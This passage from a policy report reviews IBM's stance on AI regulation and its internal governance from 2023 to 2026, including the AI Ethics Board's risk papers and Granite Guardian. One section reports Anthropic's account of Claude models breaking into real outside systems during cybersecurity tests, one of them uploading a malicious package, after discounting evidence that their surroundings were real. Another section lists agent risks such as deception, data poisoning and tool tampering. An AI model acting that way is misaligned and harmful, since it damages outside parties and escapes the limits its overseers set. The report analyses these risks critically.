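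IBM's objection to licensing is that it would entrench large companies, which can afford lawyers and long approvals, and hinder open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Marcus and Altman supported licensing but took this concern seriously. Marcus warned the senators that rules might end up keeping out "the little players", and Altman said the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. A high threshold for licensing would spare most small developers but would not help an open model above it. Such a model is the hardest case for both sides because its developer cannot withdraw it after release.

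A new agency would not solve the problem of expertise either. Blumenthal said Congress could create ten agencies and the companies would still "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientists. The same applies to the existing regulators on which IBM relies.

All the companies had something to gain. OpenAI could afford a licence, and a licence would have made it harder for newcomers to catch up. That September, Brad Smith, president of OpenAI's backer Microsoft, told the same subcommittee that licensing was a strong start, according to a summary by the Washington lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group (2023). IBM sells AI to businesses in regulated industries, along with software for documenting compliance, so rules on how AI is used create demand for its products while leaving its own model development largely unregulated. *IBM CEO Krishna* (Millward, 2026) put IBM's AI business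 at more than $4 billion in annual recurring revenue early in 2026. Marcus had no comparable product to protect, though he had built a public career on criticising systems like OpenAI's.

### Break-ins during testing

Events in 2026 tested IBM's view in a way nobody discussed at the hearing. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

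No bank or hospital was using the models for these tasks, so a law that starts from high-risk uses would have had little effect until after the damage. IBM could fairly reply that computer intrusion is already illegal, that victims can sue, and that the immediate cause was a badly configured test. But prosecutions and lawsuits come after the damage, and precision regulation has no obvious rule on how a developer must contain a model during testing.

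Marcus's review would also have missed the incidents if it applied only before mass release. Altman's proposal comes closer to covering them because he suggested licensing the development of powerful models as well as their release. But a licence would have helped only if its conditions covered the security of test environments and somebody inspected them. The incidents strongly support placing duties on developers during testing, which a government could do with or without a licence.

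### Liability and open models

Krishna has since proposed making AI developers legally liable instead of licensing them. According to an undated Sumability summary, *IBM CEO Calls for AI Developer Accountability Through Legal Liability*, he argued that companies will build safer systems if people can sue them, and he opposed both developer licences and blanket immunity. He accepted that IBM would face more legal risk as a result, though less than companies with public products like ChatGPT would.

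Krishna's statement is consistent with Montgomery's written answers if he meant lawsuits under existing law. But the threat of a lawsuit deters companies only if victims have a realistic chance of winning. Marcus told the senators that existing law has gaps, such as for misinformation spread on a massive scale, and that litigation can take a decade. Durbin and Hawley later introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people bring federal product liability claims when an AI system causes harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. The bill would strengthen the deterrent Krishna described, but through the kind of private lawsuit IBM opposed in 2023.

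In December 2023 IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a group of more than 50 companies, universities and other organisations that promotes open AI development. IBM has a business reason to promote open development, since it releases Granite models openly and sells software and services around them.

The Alliance opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and would have made them liable for catastrophic harm. Supporters of open models objected that a developer cannot shut down copies that other people hold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His objection, which was close to IBM's position, was that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting.

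### Extinction and loss of control

IBM's representatives have said much less than OpenAI's about AI escaping human control. At the hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that some AI developers might, deliberately or not, "kill all of us", and to say what rules they would make. Altman proposed a licensing agency and tests of whether models can copy themselves. Montgomery talked about transparency, explainability, impact assessments and a definition of the highest-risk uses. These are reasonable ways to address discrimination or deception, but they do little about the danger Kennedy described.

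She also opposed an open letter's call that spring for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems, arguing in her written testimony that "these systems are within our control today, as are the solutions". That October, Krishna warned against "fantastical" predictions about AI, according to Fortune's *Tech CEOs differ on AI* (2023), though the word could apply to promises as well as fears. Montgomery was speaking of the systems of 2023, and Anthropic's account of its 2026 tests makes it harder to give the same assurance about newer ones.

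### Europe and the voluntary pledges

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the closest thing to precision regulation on a large scale. It bans a few uses of AI, places strict duties on high-risk ones and requires disclosure for some others. Montgomery told Coons that this approach "makes a ton of sense". By the time the Act passed, however, lawmakers had extended it from uses to models by adding duties for developers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties for the most capable ones.

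IBM agreed to follow the code of practice for those model duties. It is one of five voluntary pledges the company has signed.

| Date | Pledge | Main promise |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Test models before release, protect their trained parameters and help people recognise AI-generated content |
| February 2024 | Munich accord on elections | Work against deceptive AI content in that year's elections |
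| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Publish a framework for managing severe risks from advanced models |
| September 2024 | EU AI Pact | Adopt an AI governance strategy, identify likely high-risk systems and train staff |
| August 2025 | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Document models and respect copyright, with safety measures for the most capable models |

Three of these pledges, the White House pledge, the Seoul pledge and the EU code, cover models before anyone has chosen a use for them. IBM was therefore willing to accept checks on the technology itself, at least where they were voluntary or the law already required them. The Seoul pledge departed furthest from precision regulation, because its signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

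### IBM and US law in 2026

In May 2026 Krishna called for a "Goldilocks" middle ground on regulation, according to Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*. He praised banking regulators for regulating the use of AI instead of treating it as a different technology, an approach IBM had argued for in 2020. He also said that government security reviews of AI should take days or weeks, which suggests he could accept some official review of AI systems.

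On 2 June 2026, Krishna applauded President Trump's order on AI and cybersecurity and stressed the need to secure open source software (*IBM Statement on A.I. Executive Order*, 2026). The next day he spoke at an Axios event, which Axios reported under the headline *IBM CEO backs Trump's narrowed AI executive order* (2026). These are the latest known IBM statements on federal AI policy. Krishna's written statement does not mention state law. Montgomery's June 2023 request for preemption remains the clearest guide to IBM's view on that subject.

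By then the White House had adopted much of what she asked for. Its March 2026 framework urged Congress to override state laws on developer liability and to avoid creating a new rulemaking agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). But the framework would also shield developers from lawsuits, and Krishna had argued that the threat of lawsuits makes AI safer. If Congress blocked state rules, created no agency and limited liability, little would remain of the accountability that IBM had proposed instead of licences.

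Congress has not settled whether federal law should override state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes that developers can meet some of these states' requirements by following equivalent federal standards, which weakens the complaint about conflicting rules. At the start of December, a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate were still debating preemption on a panel, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

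## From AI Ethics Board to Responsible Technology Board, 2023 to 2026

IBM wants the law to focus on how people use AI, and its own reviews start from the same idea. This approach is hard to apply to foundation models because a developer can finish one before anyone has decided what to use it for. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) lists this problem in IBM's public catalogue of AI risks as "incomplete usage definition". A team that doesn't specify how and where it will use a model may overlook some of the risks.

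As generative AI spread, the AI Ethics Board continued to review individual projects and also began to publish general guidance on the risks. IBM then built much of that guidance into software it sells.

### Old risks and new ones

The board's first long paper on the subject, IBM's *Foundation models* (2024), appeared in February 2024 with Montgomery and Rossi as its executive sponsors. The board sorted 49 risks and challenges into three groups:

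- Traditional risks already existed with earlier AI. In data poisoning, for example, an attacker puts false or corrupted samples into the training data to make the model behave as the attacker wants.
- Amplified risks also existed before, but foundation models make them worse. One is data bias: a model that learns from records of unequal medical care can add to the inequality.
- New risks come from the ability to generate content. One is hallucination, when a model produces false statements. The board's example is a lawyer who cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented, and whom the court then sanctioned.

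The board classed 23 of the 49 risks as new, 18 as amplified and 8 as traditional. IBM's existing tools were therefore not enough, and Bagehorn and colleagues acknowledge that toolkits such as AI Fairness 360 did not at first account for the risks specific to generative models.

The board explained most of the risks partly by how they could hurt a company. For "dangerous use" (using a model solely to harm people), the only concerns it listed were fines, damaged reputations, disruption and legal trouble for businesses. This approach suits IBM's corporate customers, but it could lead them to rank risks by their own exposure instead of by the harm to victims.

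Two of the entries relate to IBM's history. The board illustrated biased decisions with Gender Shades and named IBM among the companies whose software the study tested. The board put the error rate for lighter-skinned people at no more than 1%, which is true only of lighter-skinned men. The other entry, "informed consent", covers collecting people's data without their agreement "even when it is legally permitted to do so". Five years earlier, critics had made much the same objection to IBM's use of Flickr photographs.

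### From a catalogue to a questionnaire

In 2024 IBM turned the paper into the AI Risk Atlas, a free online catalogue with more than 60 entries. By July 2025, Bagehorn and colleagues had a version with 95 entries, including 22 on AI agents. Other catalogues are far longer. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes one from MIT with 1,725 risks drawn from 74 earlier lists. For a project team, finding the few relevant entries matters more than the catalogue's length.

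IBM addresses this with questionnaires in watsonx.governance, the software it sells for documenting and monitoring AI. Hallucination is an example of how a risk in the catalogue leads to a practical safeguard.

The Atlas entry defines hallucination as content that is inaccurate or untruthful relative to the model's training data or input. According to the entry, false output can mislead users and end up in later documents. The entry also lists the equivalent term, "confabulation", from the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so a company that uses NIST's terms can match the two.

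The next step is the questionnaire. One version covers the model alone, including problems such as biased training data, and another covers the proposed use. A third covers the combination of the two, and IBM gives hallucination as an example of the risks it can identify. Hallucination belongs in this version because an invented detail is harmless in a short story but serious in a legal brief. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework* (2025) likewise judges such flaws by how people will use the model. According to IBM's *Solution components in Governance console*, users complete the combined questionnaire while they develop and document the use case.

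Teams can use Risk Atlas Nexus, a free set of tools that IBM released with the Atlas, to find remedies for risks. A team describes its planned use, and a language model suggests which risks to consider. The model can also help fill in compliance questionnaires. The tools then link risks to detectors, which are programs that check for a problem while the system runs, and to recommended actions, which are procedures, some of them from NIST's framework. Bagehorn and colleagues name IBM's Granite Guardian models, which can check an answer for hallucination, as one source of detectors.

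Using a language model to find the risks of language models is quick, but it can miss some. Bagehorn and colleagues accept that people must still verify the results for compliance and audits. They report no test of how often the suggestions are right or whether companies that use the Atlas have fewer failures. They also point out that a company can record which risks do not apply, as evidence of good governance. An auditor would find such a record useful, but a mistaken judgement could look as well documented as a sound one.

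### What Granite Guardian detects

Granite Guardian is a family of open models that screen what users type into an AI system and what the system replies. Each check produces a "Yes" or "No" on whether a particular risk is present. Companies can also set the probability at which the model raises an alarm. A lower setting catches more harmful messages but also stops more harmless ones.

The default setting looks for harmful content in general. Users can also check for social bias, profanity, violence, sexual content, unethical behaviour and jailbreaking (attempts to get round a model's safeguards). Companies that need a faster or cheaper check can use a much smaller version that looks only for hateful, abusive and profane language.

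Three further checks apply to systems that look up documents before answering (retrieval-augmented generation). They test whether the documents are relevant to the question, whether the answer is relevant, and whether the documents support the answer. Suppose an employee asks a chatbot about holiday entitlement, and it answers 25 days when the company's policy gives 20. The last check should catch the error. But an answer taken faithfully from an outdated policy would pass, because the check only compares the answer with the document.

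*Granite Guardian* (2024) lists two other limits. IBM trained and tested the models on English, although it has customers worldwide. The models may also give unexpected or unsafe results under adversarial attack. This is a serious weakness in a jailbreak detector, which is meant to catch attackers, so a company would be unwise to rely on it as its only defence.

### The board's paper on AI agents

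In March 2025 the board turned to AI agents, which can choose actions and carry them out without constant human supervision. IBM was already using them. Its AskHR assistant handled 94% of employees' queries to the human resources department and about 10.1 million interactions a year, according to IBM's *AI agents* (2025). The same paper lists job losses among the social effects that agents could make worse.

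The board reused its earlier labels and marked five risks as new:

- An agent can introduce bias into a database by changing it, and then act on the biased data.
- It can repeat unnecessary actions, in the worst case in an endless loop that uses up computing power.
- Attackers can tamper with the outside tools and data it relies on, for instance to trick it into downloading malware.
- It can call the wrong tool or give the right tool the wrong instructions, which the board calls function-calling hallucination.
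- It can pass personal or confidential information to other tools and agents.

The most serious risk in the paper is probably "misaligned actions", which the board marked as amplified rather than new. These are actions that conflict with human values or an organisation's policies. For example, an agent might apply a learned goal to a situation nobody foresaw, or use deception to complete a task. The break-ins that Anthropic reported in September 2026 fit this description, so the board had identified the general danger 18 months earlier. But it did not rank the risks by severity or likelihood, and it included an agent that favours certain tools for no good reason under the same heading.

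Many of the controls come from IBM's consulting business. It gives each agent a narrow job and only the tools that job requires, and limits the agent to what the person using it is authorised to do. It records the agent's actions and the inputs behind them, and tests each component separately and with the others. To catch endless loops, it tracks elapsed time, the amount of text processed and the number of failed attempts. The board also suggests making people take longer before they accept an AI's recommendation, or having the AI question their reasoning instead of giving its own answer.

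Restricting an agent's tools is the best of these controls against break-ins, because it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. An agent with no internet connection cannot attack an outside company. In Anthropic's tests, however, a misconfiguration had left internet access on, so somebody also has to check that the restriction works.

The paper is weaker on irreversible actions. The board identifies irreversibility as a characteristic of agents but does not recommend that a person approve such actions in advance. It says only that IBM's use case assessment includes a question about human involvement and that IBM puts "appropriate human oversight" in place. A firm rule requiring advance approval would be safer for an agent that can delete records or send money.

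Like the 2024 paper, this one contributed to IBM's products. The Atlas now has an entry for function-calling hallucination, and Granite Guardian can check for it. In its five-year review, IBM called the Atlas a "prime example" of the board's work contributing to the company's products and research. The board's work therefore reaches far more companies than an internal committee's normally could, but the board also now helps create products for IBM to sell while judging the company's projects.

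### Montgomery's departure and the new name

On 13 May 2025, Bloomberg Law's *GM Hires IBM's Top AI Governance Lawyer as Ex-Law Head Exits* (2025) reported that General Motors had hired Montgomery as its chief privacy and trust officer, the title she had held at IBM. An IBM spokesman confirmed that she was leaving but would not say whether the company planned to replace her.

Betsy Greytok now chairs the board with Rossi. She already knew its work from contributing to the 2024 paper on foundation models. IBM's responsible technology page gives her no title other than co-chair and does not name the head of the Office. The Office still had its old name when it issued IBM's *Agentic AI* (2025), a set of slides on the risks of agents.

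Montgomery co-chaired the board and ran the Office. If Greytok does not run the Office, IBM has split those roles between two people.

It is also unclear when the board was renamed. IBM mentions the new name in its anniversary article but does not say when the name changed. The board published its agents paper under the old name in March 2025, and Bloomberg Law still called it the AI ethics board that May. The board was therefore most likely renamed after Montgomery's departure, though the reporter could have used an old name.

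The board's remit already extended beyond AI before its name changed. An earlier version of IBM's ethics page described the board as responsible for "AI and other technologies". IBM's current description of the board refers to "AI and other emerging technologies", and the company's responsible technology page gives quantum computing as an example.

On that page, Greytok and Rossi compare governance to the brakes on a car, which "aren't there to stop us" but let the company go faster. The comparison is odd coming from the board's chairs, because the board can stop a project, as it did with the fever checks.

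### The principles rewritten

With the new name came a new Responsible Technology and Governance Framework, which IBM was using in 2026. It has three principles, four pillars and three "impact dimensions". The main changes from the 2018 principles and the five pillars are these:

| Subject | Earlier wording | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "AI" augments "human intelligence" | "Technology" augments "human capabilities" |
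| Data | "data and insights belong to their creator" | "responsible data governance" |
| Openness | "must be transparent and explainable" | "should be open and transparent" |
| Explainability | A pillar of its own | Part of the transparency pillar |
| Fairness | A pillar of its own | "Fairness and Human Value Alignment" |
| Wider effects | No separate category | Human agency, societal wellbeing and environmental sustainability |

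In the most important change, IBM replaced a promise to clients about data ownership with a call for the "responsible collection, sharing, and use of data". The new principle could protect people whom the old one left out, such as a bank's borrowers or the people in the Flickr photographs, but it is vaguer because IBM decides what counts as responsible. Clients that relied on the published principle now have a weaker assurance, though those whose contracts settle ownership are unaffected. IBM gives no reason for the change.

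Explainability now falls under the transparency pillar, which calls for AI systems to provide "explanations and sufficient observability". Observability means that people can see what a system is doing. This suits agents, because the board's 2025 paper acknowledged that explanations of their actions may be imprecise or impossible to obtain. A record of each step helps an engineer find a fault, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know why they were refused a loan. Without a separate pillar for explainability, a reviewer might accept the record in place of a reason.

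IBM also softened the language of its pillars. Under the old pillars, AI "must be secure and robust" and "must" protect privacy, but the new ones use "should" throughout. The change may be only stylistic, but "should" in a rule usually leaves room for exceptions, and a project team that wanted one could point to the wording.

Other additions reflect the board's recent papers. The fairness pillar now covers hateful content and harmful actions. The robustness pillar covers the unpredictable behaviour of other AI systems, a problem for any company whose agents interact with agents run by others. The privacy pillar now includes respect for copyright, which gives reviewers a reason to ask about the writers and artists whose work was used to train a model.

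The framework suits quantum computing less well. Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to do certain calculations much faster than ordinary machines, and a powerful enough one could break much of today's encryption. The new principles cover quantum computing because they apply to technology in general, but the four pillars are still called "Pillars of Trustworthy AI" and are all about AI systems. A reviewer with a quantum project would have the broad principles and the impact dimensions, but no specific standard for security or privacy.

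Under the environmental dimension, technology should be "intentionally efficient" and support long-term value and "sustainable growth". The board's 2024 paper was more specific, naming carbon emissions and the water that cools data centres. Efficiency alone does not limit either, because a model that uses half the energy per request will use more in total if people make three times as many requests. A limit on total energy use, or a duty to report it, would give the board a rule to enforce.

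The framework does not repeat IBM's 2017 promise that AI systems "will and should remain within human control". Its nearest equivalent says technology should "augment human agency, trust, and well-being", which an AI agent could do while acting with little supervision. IBM's reviewers still ask about human oversight in the use case assessment, so the company has not abandoned the idea. But the promise would matter more now than in 2017, when few of IBM's systems could act on their own.
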